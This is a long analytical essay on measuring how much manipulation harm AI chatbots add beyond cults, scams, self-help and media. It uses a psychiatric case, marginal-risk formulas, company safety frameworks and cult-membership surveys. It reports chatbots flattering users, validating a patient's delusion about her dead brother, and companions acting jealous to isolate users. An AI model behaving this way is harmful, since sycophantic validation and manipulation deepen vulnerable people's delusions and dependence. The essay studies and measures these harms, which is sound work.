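# Measuring how much manipulation harm AI adds to that of cults, self-help, scams and media figures

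## What it means for AI to add harm

Cults, swindlers, self-help movements and media personalities led people into false beliefs, ruinous payments and one-sided attachments long before chatbots existed. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have linked similar harms to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The harm that AI adds, called its marginal risk, is the harm that exists with AI minus the harm that would have existed without it. Doctors, courts and companies can observe the harm that happens with AI, but anyone estimating the added harm has to infer the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without AI.

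### A case from San Francisco

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describes one of the first clinical cases in print. "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took a prescribed stimulant, and had no history of psychosis. She knew how language models work. After being on call left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Along with more ordinary requests, she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

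She stayed up for another sleepless night, giving ChatGPT details about her dead brother and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. It also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life. As her conviction grew, it reassured her: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

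Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She also returned to long conversations with ChatGPT, which was now running GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, short of sleep again after air travel, she relapsed and spent three more days in hospital.

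Pierre and colleagues argue both ways about whether Ms. A would have become delusional without the chatbot. The chat logs from before her first admission persuaded them that ChatGPT had helped the delusion to form, whereas a television never helps to form a patient's delusion that it is addressing him. Her relapse suggests the chatbot mattered less, because the delusion came back largely without its encouragement. However, neither episode isolates the chatbot's effect. Before both, Ms. A was sleeping badly, taking a stimulant and using ChatGPT intensively, and before the second she had also stopped taking the drug that had made her well. The relapse is also weaker evidence against the chatbot's role than it may seem, since a delusion that has formed once may be easier to revive.

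### Five possible answers

Ms. A might have stayed well without the chatbot. If so, hers is a new case, and both hospital stays count as harm that AI added. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case, told López González that chatbot use might trigger psychosis, as lost sleep or certain drugs can. By the fall of 2026 he was telling UCSF Magazine, in *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, that a chatbot was unlikely to trigger an episode in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he did not rule it out. Ms. A's case cannot settle the question, because she had several risk factors, including what she called a longstanding tendency to magical thinking.

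Harm that comes through AI is displaced if it would otherwise have come from another source. For example, a bereaved woman inclined to magical thinking who broke down after talking to a chatbot might otherwise have broken down after visiting a medium or an online forum about contact with the dead. Displaced harm adds nothing to the total unless the AI version is worse. People in a first episode of psychosis often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and they can use a chatbot instead. This gives some support to the idea of displacement, but it doesn't show whether a page of search results would have done the same damage as a conversation.

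A chatbot may also worsen an illness that was already developing. Sarma says such patients "got sick faster, or they got more sick" than they otherwise would have. The added harm is then only the extra severity and the time by which the episode came early. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a plainer example, a man who had turned to a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, and that idea became a considerable part of his delusions. The drug accounts for the onset, so the chatbot plausibly added only some of the delusions' content and perhaps some of their persistence.

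In other patients, AI is only the subject matter of the delusion. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* notes that delusions reliably absorb the technology of their day. A patient who would once have feared the radio now fears the chatbot. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, gives the example of someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop without the chatbot. Heavy use can also be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes many showers when mania is coming on, but the showers don't cause the mania. AI adds no harm in these cases, however prominent the chatbot is in the patient's account.

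Finally, AI may prevent harm. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about the risks of chatbots, acknowledges that some users report that chatbots eased their suicidal thoughts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies finding that chatbots built for mental health care bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression. For a person who would have been worse off without the chatbot, the added harm is negative. These people rarely appear in published cases, because hospitals don't write up admissions that were avoided. For that reason alone, any collection of published cases will lean towards harm.

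Torous and two co-authors have proposed a different classification, based on the part AI plays in an episode: catalyst of a new illness, amplifier of an existing one, co-author of a story that moves the patient to act, or object of the delusion. This is useful to clinicians, but apart from the catalyst category, it mostly leaves open what would have happened without AI. Their example of a co-author is the chatbot that reinforced a British teenager's statement that he was an assassin, before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Calling the chatbot a co-author doesn't settle whether he would have gone without it. An illness made worse seems to fit the published facts of Ms. A's first episode best, though a new case remains possible.

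### What the terms mean

Manipulation influences people by getting round their reasoning, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that they can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes roughly the same distinction but adds that the manipulator circumvents reason "deliberately". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses covertness and the use of weaknesses in people's judgment. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

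The dispute affects whether a case like Ms. A's counts as manipulation. If manipulation requires a deliberate manipulator, arguably nobody manipulated her, because no person set out to convince her that her brother was reachable. If it requires only that the influence bypass her judgment, the reassurance that she was not crazy plausibly counts, while the list of her brother's traces online looks more like information. Defining manipulation by how it works is more useful for measuring added harm, because researchers can then compare a chatbot with a cult recruiter without first settling what, if anything, a chatbot intends.

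Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done to anyone whose reasoning another party tries to subvert, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person changes a belief or behaviour in a way that harms them. The European Union's AI Act addresses outcome harm, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, so the number of manipulative messages is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

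Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, typically through delusions, hallucinations or badly disordered thought. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the American diagnostic manual's definition of delusions: "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". An over-valued idea falls short of delusion. *Folie à Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of believers who donate so much money that they struggle to pay the rent but still function for most purposes. An AI-linked delusion is a fixed false belief that began, grew or took its content in connection with chatbot use. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses a narrower term that covers only beliefs a person builds up through sustained exchanges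 with the AI, which excludes patients who merely fear it.

A cult is a group that heavily controls and exploits its members, though many scholars prefer the terms "new religious movement" or "high-control group". A self-help group brings people together to cope with a shared problem or improve themselves, and ranges from free weekly meetings to expensive courses under a charismatic leader. Psychiatrists do not ordinarily call the beliefs of such groups delusions, however strange, because they exempt ideas that a whole community holds. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* points out that if social media lead a thousand people to the same bizarre belief, none of them is psychotic, but if chatbots lead a thousand people to a different bizarre belief each, all of them may be. Counting delusions would therefore make cults look almost harmless compared with chatbots. A fair comparison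 needs a measure that applies to both, such as money lost or days in hospital.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the person. Chatbots do not fit this definition neatly because they reply. Torous considers this the main difference between chatbots and older media. He can convince a patient that the television is not talking to them, but the chatbot really is. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It arises partly because developers train models towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

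### Three ways AI enters

A chatbot misled Ms. A without any human intending it. The right comparison is with Ms. A in a world without chatbots, where she would still have her illness or grief and could still turn to search engines, psychics and friends. Most of the uncertainty is about how her medical condition would have progressed in that world.

Fraud is different because the criminal intends the harm and uses AI as a tool, for example to clone a voice and impersonate a victim's son. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who sent millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as loved ones. The harm AI adds depends on what the criminal would have done without it. He might have made the same call with a worse impression, reached fewer people, or committed a different kind of crime. The criminal's costs and success rate therefore matter more than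 the victim's state of mind. Scams that use AI could also become more common without any increase in the total number of scams. Bengio and colleagues find too little data to establish how much AI increases the overall risk.

Companies also design some products to hold attention, above all AI companions, which are chatbots that take the role of a friend or lover. Some have tens of millions of active users. The companies intend the engagement, but presumably not the loneliness or dependence that may follow, and any harm is spread thinly over many people. How much harm AI adds depends on what users would otherwise have done with those hours. One might have spent the evening with friends, and another watching television or alone in an empty flat. This may partly explain why studies disagree. Bengio and colleagues cite some that associate heavy companion use with more loneliness, others in which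 chatbots relieve it, and others that find no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

A single figure for "harm from AI manipulation" would have to add up the results of these separate comparisons, which also overlap. Nobody meant ChatGPT to encourage Ms. A's delusion, but Pierre and colleagues trace its agreeableness to the aim of making chatbots engaging, so her case also partly belongs with products designed to hold attention.

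### Two readings of the same reports

Sceptics point to the number of users. In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, Masley (2025) assumed one billion weekly chatbot users and estimated, from the prevalence of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, that about one person in 444 is highly prone to religious delusions. At that rate, about 2.25 million delusion-prone people use chatbots every week, even if chatbots never change anyone's mind. Masley compared this with a guess, based on an alarmed headline, that 10,000 people believe a chatbot is God. Some of the 2.25 million were bound to bring their delusions to a chatbot, and Masley argues that without one, people who spiral into conspiracy theories "would have probably just used Google".

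A LessWrong reply, *LLM-induced craziness and base rates*, objects that the guess of 10,000 more or less assumes the conclusion, since chatbots might be validating and worsening the delusions of all 2.25 million people. The objection is sound, although its author also expects the true number to be small. Masley's arithmetic shows that many disturbing stories would reach the newspapers even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, so the stories alone cannot prove an effect. But the arithmetic cannot rule out an effect either, because a harmful product would be most likely to hurt those same 2.25 million people.

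Clinicians' reports differ. Torous expected many patients in Boston and never saw them. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did notice a rise in AI-related delusions and searched their records. They found that such cases were rare overall and most common in first episodes of psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). This could mean that chatbots bring on first episodes, or that people at the start of an illness turn to chatbots to explain what is happening to them.

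The alarmed reading starts from how chatbots differ from human listeners, who get tired, bored or irritated, and most of whom will contradict a strange idea or politely change the subject. Augustin and colleagues point out that a chatbot can go on elaborating the idea indefinitely, and they cite a press report of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking with one. A chatbot also builds on the user's own beliefs and returns them with more detail and confidence, whereas a cult leader teaches an existing doctrine. Dohnány and colleagues argue that this creates a loop where each side's statements strengthen the other's. In 300 simulated conversations, they found that paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa. Both sides were language models, though, so the results show how chatbots respond to paranoia but provide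 little evidence of how people do.

Flatterers, fortune-tellers and isolated couples who come to share one delusion provided something similar before AI chatbots did. AI seems to be new in combining constant access, agreement and tailoring to one person, at almost no cost. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) similarly emphasizes continuous feedback, emotional mirroring and permanent availability, but makes no causal claim. Augustin and colleagues take the danger seriously but acknowledge that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion.

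Both readings could be partly true. Most AI-linked delusions could be coincidental while a minority are not, and with a billion users even a small minority would be a large number of people. But the two readings imply different totals. If wide use explains everything, the number of people who become psychotic each year stays the same, and only the share who talk about chatbots rises. If constant access to a chatbot that keeps responding does real damage, more people fall ill, or the same people fall ill sooner and more severely. Displacement makes this harder to test, because the total would also stay the same if chatbots triggered episodes that a guru or a forum would otherwise have triggered.

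## Choosing the harm, the population and the comparison

The sceptical and alarmed readings predict different totals, but nobody can check a total before deciding what to count. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found that much of a similar disagreement, over the misuse of freely downloadable AI models, arose because researchers had analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Anyone estimating the harm AI adds has to choose a harm, a group of people, a period, a unit and an alternative to compare AI with, and each choice can change the answer.

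### What to count, and in whom

Ms. A, the patient from San Francisco, can count as one person, two hospital admissions or ten days in hospital. Any of these units works, as long as the human comparison uses the same one. Subtracting the number of people in cults from the number of chatbot users in hospital would be meaningless. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) lists eleven kinds of harm to choose from, from death and deception to lost time and money, and these harms have no natural common unit.

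Companies' definitions can leave out the harms that matter here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A thousand separate psychiatric admissions might not count as such an incident. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but the term mainly covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has set risk tiers for weapons and cyberattacks but not for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory.

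The same harm can look large or negligible depending on whether it is counted per conversation or per person. Suppose a million people each have 500 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 100 of them develop an AI-linked delusion. That is one case per 5 million conversations, or one per 10,000 people. Counting by person is better, partly because a delusion can build up over many conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that outputs that are acceptable one at a time could contribute to severe harm through repetition, order and feedback, but it doesn't present this as a finding. Counting by person also allows a comparison with cults, because nobody counts conversations in cults.

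The length of the counting period matters because AI may bring an illness forward. Suppose a chatbot triggers an episode in October that would otherwise have come in March. A count that stops in December would include an extra case, but a two-year count would not, because the episode would have happened within the two years anyway. This is a reason to count over a long period, but chatbots change quickly, so a long count would mix the effects of different products. Ms. A, for example, was using a different model by her second admission.

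The risk also depends on which population is measured. Masley estimates that one person in 444 is highly prone to religious delusions, so a million users would include about 2,250 such people. If all 100 cases came from this group, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 for users in general and more than 4 in 100 for people in the group. A psychiatrist advising a patient with bipolar disorder needs something closer to the second figure, but applying it to all million users would overstate the number of cases by a factor of more than 400.

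It also helps to state the added risk in absolute terms. A 1% increase in a harm that affects one person in a hundred adds 200 times as many cases as a 50% increase in a harm that affects one in a million (one per 10,000 people, compared with one per 2 million). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of older industries that specify both the number and the unit. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators do not accept a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. For delusions, the natural unit is cases per person per year.

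### Six steps, applied to one harm

Kapoor and colleagues devised their method for a dispute about open foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models whose weights anyone can download. They asked how much misuse these models add beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already allow. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

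In one of their two worked examples, finding flaws in software, they judged the added risk low because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. In the other, fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but the new models let people without expertise make them of a chosen person, and the defences were weak.

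The method has six steps. This example applies them to adult chatbot users over one year. The harm is admission to a psychiatric hospital with a delusion that formed or grew in conversation with a chatbot.

1. Identify the threat. Kapoor and colleagues ask who would misuse the model and how. Ms. A's case had no such culprit, so the analyst has to name a mechanism instead, such as long conversations in which the chatbot affirms a false belief and adds detail to it.
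2. Establish the existing risk. Some of these adults would have entered hospital with delusions in a world without chatbots, whether through illness alone or with the help of a guru or an online forum.
3. Describe the existing defences. Relatives contradict strange ideas, doctors notice symptoms and antipsychotic drugs often work. The first of these may fail if nobody else knows about the conversations.
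4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have shown adds nothing. One that persuades somebody whom the search results would have left unconvinced does add harm.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Ms. A found GPT-5 harder to manipulate than GPT-4o, which suggests that developers can reduce the risk by changing the model, although she relapsed while using it.
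6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A doctor who never asks about chatbot use will not record it, for example, so some cases will be missing from any count.

Ms. A's doctors could take the first step and discuss the fourth and sixth, but no single case can supply the second, an estimate of the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates that risk from historical rates, past cases and expert advice, then uses the estimate to work out how much language models add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates the baseline from the added risk, and expresses both as expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For delusions, the historical rates would need adjusting, because the right comparison is with the present year without AI, and other things have changed since chatbots arrived.

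### Against which alternative

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, write the definition of marginal risk as a formula:

MR = R_new − R_baseline

MR is the marginal risk, R_new is the risk of the new system, and R_baseline is the risk of whatever it replaces. Their example is an organisation that wants to replace one of its two human assessors of applications with a language model. Nobody knows which applications deserved to succeed, so nobody can measure the absolute risk of either arrangement. But the organisation can run both on the same applications and study where their decisions differ.

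Only part of this carries over to manipulation. Researchers can compare how a chatbot and a human listener reply to the same message, but they cannot observe how the same patient's life would go with each. Chen and colleagues also treat risk as a list of separate items, such as safety, privacy and cost, and call one system better only if it is no worse on any chosen item and better on at least one. A chatbot may cost its user less than a guru but be worse to consult at three in the morning. Under this rule, neither would count as better until someone decided how much each item matters.

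Researchers also have to choose a baseline. Knox and colleagues use two, a world without the AI companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. Under the second, a companion that discourages its user from seeing friends by acting jealous does harm, by their definition, if a better design would not have isolated him. This baseline suits a court or a designer asking what the company should have done. To measure what AI adds to the harm people already did to each other, researchers need the first baseline.

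Safety researchers also distinguish between pre-AI and post-AI baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses a post-AI baseline when it treats an open model as adding minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

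A pre-AI baseline needs a date, and the right date depends on the harm. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For manipulation, 2023 is too late because ChatGPT was in wide use by then. AI companions such as Replika existed even in 2021. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who, in about 2022, was avoiding the chatbot because they worried about what would happen to it without them. The cleanest baseline is therefore a present-day world without conversational AI, regardless of when that technology began.

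A post-AI baseline can hide a large harm. Suppose two chatbots flatter users equally, and each causes 50 cases of delusion a year that would not have happened without AI. If either closed, its users would move to the other and develop delusions there. Measured against the post-AI baseline, each chatbot therefore adds no cases, although together they add 100 a year compared with a world without AI.

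Small increases can also go unnoticed when each release is compared only with the one before it. Suppose there are 100 cases a year at first, and each of ten successive releases raises the yearly number by 5%. A company that considers any increase under 10% minor would approve all ten, but the yearly number would end up 63% higher than at the start, because 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63. If the company compared every release with the original 100 cases, the total increase would pass 10% at the second release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use inconsistent and shifting baselines, which can let the total risk rise undetected.

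### When competitors set the baseline

Some companies have written the post-AI baseline into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. It would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would stay more protective than the other developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's third framework partly because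 it allowed such comparisons to justify deployment.

The companies wrote these clauses for catastrophes such as biological attacks, where the reasoning has some force. A terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little when a second model drops its safeguards, provided he knows about the first and can easily switch to it. With delusions, however, someone like Ms. A is newly exposed if the company whose chatbot she uses relaxes its safeguards, because she isn't looking for the most dangerous chatbot. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk of "AI psychosis" is likely to grow with the number of people exposed, whatever competitors are doing.

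Critics go further and object that "marginal risk" makes an old excuse, that everyone else is doing it, sound respectable. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also imagine someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that precautions at that mine would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

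The fullest reply from a company is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its contribution is small. Its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on marginal risk.

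In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI largely accept the argument about pausing. They had feared that Anthropic's earlier policy gave it a reason to call an increase small when it wasn't, and they welcome the new reports. But they point out that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work. The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, so none of these promises applies to a case like Ms. A's.

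The objection is strongest against the post-AI baseline and against treating a small difference as permission, and much weaker against subtracting a baseline at all. If the baseline is a world without any conversational AI, all chatbots count together and no company can excuse its chatbot's harm by pointing to another company's. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks. The objection is still right that a person ruined by a chatbot is no better off because a guru would have done the same, and that a low marginal risk does not excuse the company that ran the chatbot.

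### A working formula

To combine new, displaced and prevented harm in one figure, let an average case from a human source count as 1. The added harm M is then:

M = N × h × (s − d) − B

N is the number of people exposed to the AI, and h is each person's risk of an AI-linked case over the chosen period. The severity ratio s is the harm of an average AI-linked case divided by that of an average human-sourced one. If the average human-sourced case leads to 10 days in hospital and the average AI-linked case leads to 13, s is 1.3. The displacement share d is the fraction of AI-linked cases that would have occurred anyway, and B is the harm that AI prevents.

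The formula comes from comparing the same people with and without AI. With AI, there are N × h AI-linked cases with an average severity of s, so the harm is N × h × s. Without AI, a fraction d of those cases would still have happened, with an average severity of 1, so the harm would be N × h × d. The difference is N × h × (s − d). Some other people would have been harmed without AI but were not, so B is also subtracted.

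In an invented example, a million users each face a risk of 1 in 10,000, the displacement share is 0.8 and B is zero. This gives 100 AI-linked cases, 80 of which would have happened anyway. If AI-linked cases are no worse than others, the added harm is 100 × (1 − 0.8), or 20 case-equivalents. If they are 30% worse, it is 100 × (1.3 − 0.8), or 50. The 20 new cases contribute 26 of those 50, because each counts as 1.3. The other 24 come from the 80 displaced cases, each of which is worse by 0.3. Showing that four in five cases would have happened anyway would therefore rule out only part of the harm.

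| Situation, with 100 AI-linked cases and B = 0 | s | d | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cases displaced, none worse | 1 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Most cases displaced, all 30% worse | 1.3 | 0.8 | 50 |
| All cases displaced, all 30% worse | 1.3 | 1 | 30 |
| AI only the theme of the delusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Most cases displaced, all 30% milder | 0.7 | 0.8 | −10 |

In the third row, AI worsens a harm it did not create, and that still counts as added harm. In the fourth, AI adds nothing, because the same illness would have occurred without it, with a different theme. In the last, chatbots draw people away from something more damaging, such as an abusive group, so total harm falls even though 20 of the cases are new.

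The formula is easy to misuse in two ways. First, h has to include every AI-linked case, even the coincidental ones, because subtracting d would otherwise remove the coincidences a second time. Second, the formula assumes that displaced cases would have been of average severity. Suppose the patients with AI-themed delusions have schizophrenia, and their illness is twice as severe as the average case but would have been just as severe without AI. Entering s = 2 and d = 1 would wrongly attribute one extra case-equivalent per patient to AI. Multiplying d by the severity those cases would have had anyway corrects this, giving 2 − 1 × 2 = 0.

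With 100 cases, an error of 0.1 in either s or d changes the estimated added harm by 10 case-equivalents. That is a large share of the result when most cases are displaced. For example, if s is 1, raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the added harm from 20 to 10.

B can matter just as much. If chatbots kept one user in 50,000 from an average case of harm, they would prevent 20 cases among a million users and offset all 20 case-equivalents added in the first row. Whether to subtract one from the other is a moral question. Knox and colleagues decline to weigh harm to some people against benefits to others. Anyone who agrees with them can report B separately, as 20 case-equivalents added and 20 prevented, which is more informative than a net figure of zero.

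## How much harm cults and self-help groups do without AI

The formula counts an average case of harm from a human source as 1, so anyone using it needs to know roughly how many such cases there are and what they are like. Many people meet a cult recruiter, fewer attend a meeting, fewer still join, and some of those who join stay for years or come to harm. Writers on cults often quote a figure for one of these stages as if it described another, which explains some of their disagreements.

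### A thousand workshop guests

The best-known count comes from a study of the Unification Church, a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954 and whose members were known as Moonies. By the mid-1970s, many Western parents believed the church had brainwashed their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their children and lock them up until they gave up the faith. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, wanted to know whether the church's methods were that powerful. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that it took about two years before she could begin on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members from which to choose interviewees at random.

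She interviewed members, usually for eight hours or more, handed out questionnaires and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* gives her samples as 224 British members, 217 people who had attended a workshop and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book about the study, reports that 4% of the whole group were full-time members two years later.

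Accounts of the study differ about the stage in between. Sexton writes that 10% joined for more than a week, while other writers say 8%. In Barker's own summary, which has no one-week cut-off, 90% resisted the pressure to join. That means 10% joined at all, and the 8% may be those who lasted beyond the first week. Some writers also report that 90% had no further involvement, which is a stronger claim than Barker's, because a guest could come back for another weekend without ever joining. In every account, at most 10% joined for more than a week. Barker notes that the psychiatrist Marc Galanter's American study of 104 potential converts produced very similar results at about the same time.

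Most people who came into contact with the church never attended a workshop. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes an estimate that fewer than one in 200 people who visited a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later. If that is right, and if nearly all members came through workshops, at most one visitor in eight attended a workshop (0.5% divided by 4%), and 40 lasting members would have required more than 8,000 visitors. The estimate is shaky, though, because the same passage says only that "fewer than 25%" of workshop guests joined for more than a week. Nobody seems to have counted the people members stopped in the street, who were far more numerous.

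The Unification Church stayed small because so many members left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, doubts that it ever had more than a few thousand members in the West, or more than a few hundred in Britain, during the late 1970s and 1980s. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, the chair of FAIR, a group that campaigned against cults, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since he may have been counting people who had already left.

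Barker also remembers students in Helsinki telling her there were no Moonies in Finland, half an hour after she had drunk coffee with five of them. A month later, students in British Columbia told her there were hundreds in the province, but there were only four, and she took a couple of days to find them.

### Whether one in ten is a lot

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". According to Sexton, members never left guests alone, smothered them with affection, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church. But nine in ten guests went home, and Barker judged joining to be much closer to a rational choice than to brainwashing. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, makes a similar argument from the size of the groups. The Unification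 Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members, and he thinks a technique as powerful as critics feared would have produced a much larger movement.

Defenders of the idea of mind control accept the figures but draw the opposite conclusion. They reply that no serious researcher ever thought mind control works on everyone, and that it can be real even if it fails on most people. They also think 4% is remarkably high. At the American evangelist Billy Graham's crusades, only about 1% of the audience came forward when invited to commit themselves to Christ. Those who did then went back to their jobs and families, whereas the Moonies became full-time missionaries.

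Graham's 1% and Barker's 4% are shares of different groups. Graham's is a share of everyone in the audience, presumably including people who came out of curiosity, while Barker's is a share of people who had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church. Of everyone who visited a Moonie centre, the church kept fewer than 0.5%, which is lower than Graham's figure. But that comparison is unfair to the church, because walking to the front of a stadium takes a few minutes, and Barker was counting people who were still working full time for the church after two years. A fair comparison would need the same starting group and the same level of commitment.

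The figures also don't show how many people joined because of the pressure. Some of the 100 might have joined even if they had only read a pamphlet, and others might have joined only because of the constant company that weekend. To tell how many were in each group, a researcher would have needed similar guests who heard the same teachings without the flattery and constant company. Barker did use control groups, but she used them to find out what kind of person becomes a Moonie.

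What recruits were not told is better evidence of manipulation. Sexton reports that 18% of American members said they had not realised they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined. Keeping this from recruits counts as manipulation, even if it rarely worked. The dispute over brainwashing matters less for a baseline than its participants thought, because a method that fails nine times in ten can still do a lot of harm if enough people go through it.

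### Surveys of the wider population

The Unification Church was one group among thousands. Barker, in *New Religious Movements*, estimates that Europe alone could have more than 2,000 new religious groups. The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), an American network of researchers, former members and families, has files on over 4,000 groups but declines to guess how many are likely to harm their members.

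Several researchers have therefore surveyed the public instead. Most of the results below come from ICSA's summary. Chagnon reports the Quebec survey in *Religion and Identity*, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *New Religious Movements* reports the Canada-wide one.

| Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high school students, San Francisco Bay Area, 1980 | Being in a cult now | 1.6% |
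| The same students | Being in a cult now or in the past | 3.1% |
| High school students in two Boston suburbs, 1984 | Being in a cult now | 3% and 1.5% |
| Adults in San Francisco and Montreal, 1982 | Ever taking part in a new religious or "para-religious" movement | About 20% |
| The same adults | Ever taking part in a group that people often consider a cult | Roughly 2–5% |
| Residents of Quebec | Ever taking part in a religious movement of Eastern inspiration | 5.4% |
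| Canadians, 1982 | Involvement in a new religion | A fraction of 1% |
| 1,517 Spaniards aged 14 to 29, 1992 | Being in a cult now | 0.5% |
| Americans in a general opinion poll, 1993 | Ever being in "a cult or what others might consider a cult" | About 1% |
| Over 1,000 physicians, 1993 | Involvement of the physician or a relative in a harmful group | 2.2% |
| 695 psychologists, 2008 | Personal experience of cults, their own or a relative's | 13.1% |

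The San Francisco students took part in a survey by the psychologists Zimbardo and Hartley, who drew a random sample of schools across nine counties. ICSA reports that 3% of the students were members of cultic groups, but that figure covers only students whom a cult member had approached. Sixteen of the thousand students said they were current members, and fifteen said they were former members. Zimbardo and Hartley let the students decide what counted as a cult, and the groups they named included the Hare Krishna movement, the Ku Klux Klan and one called New Wave.

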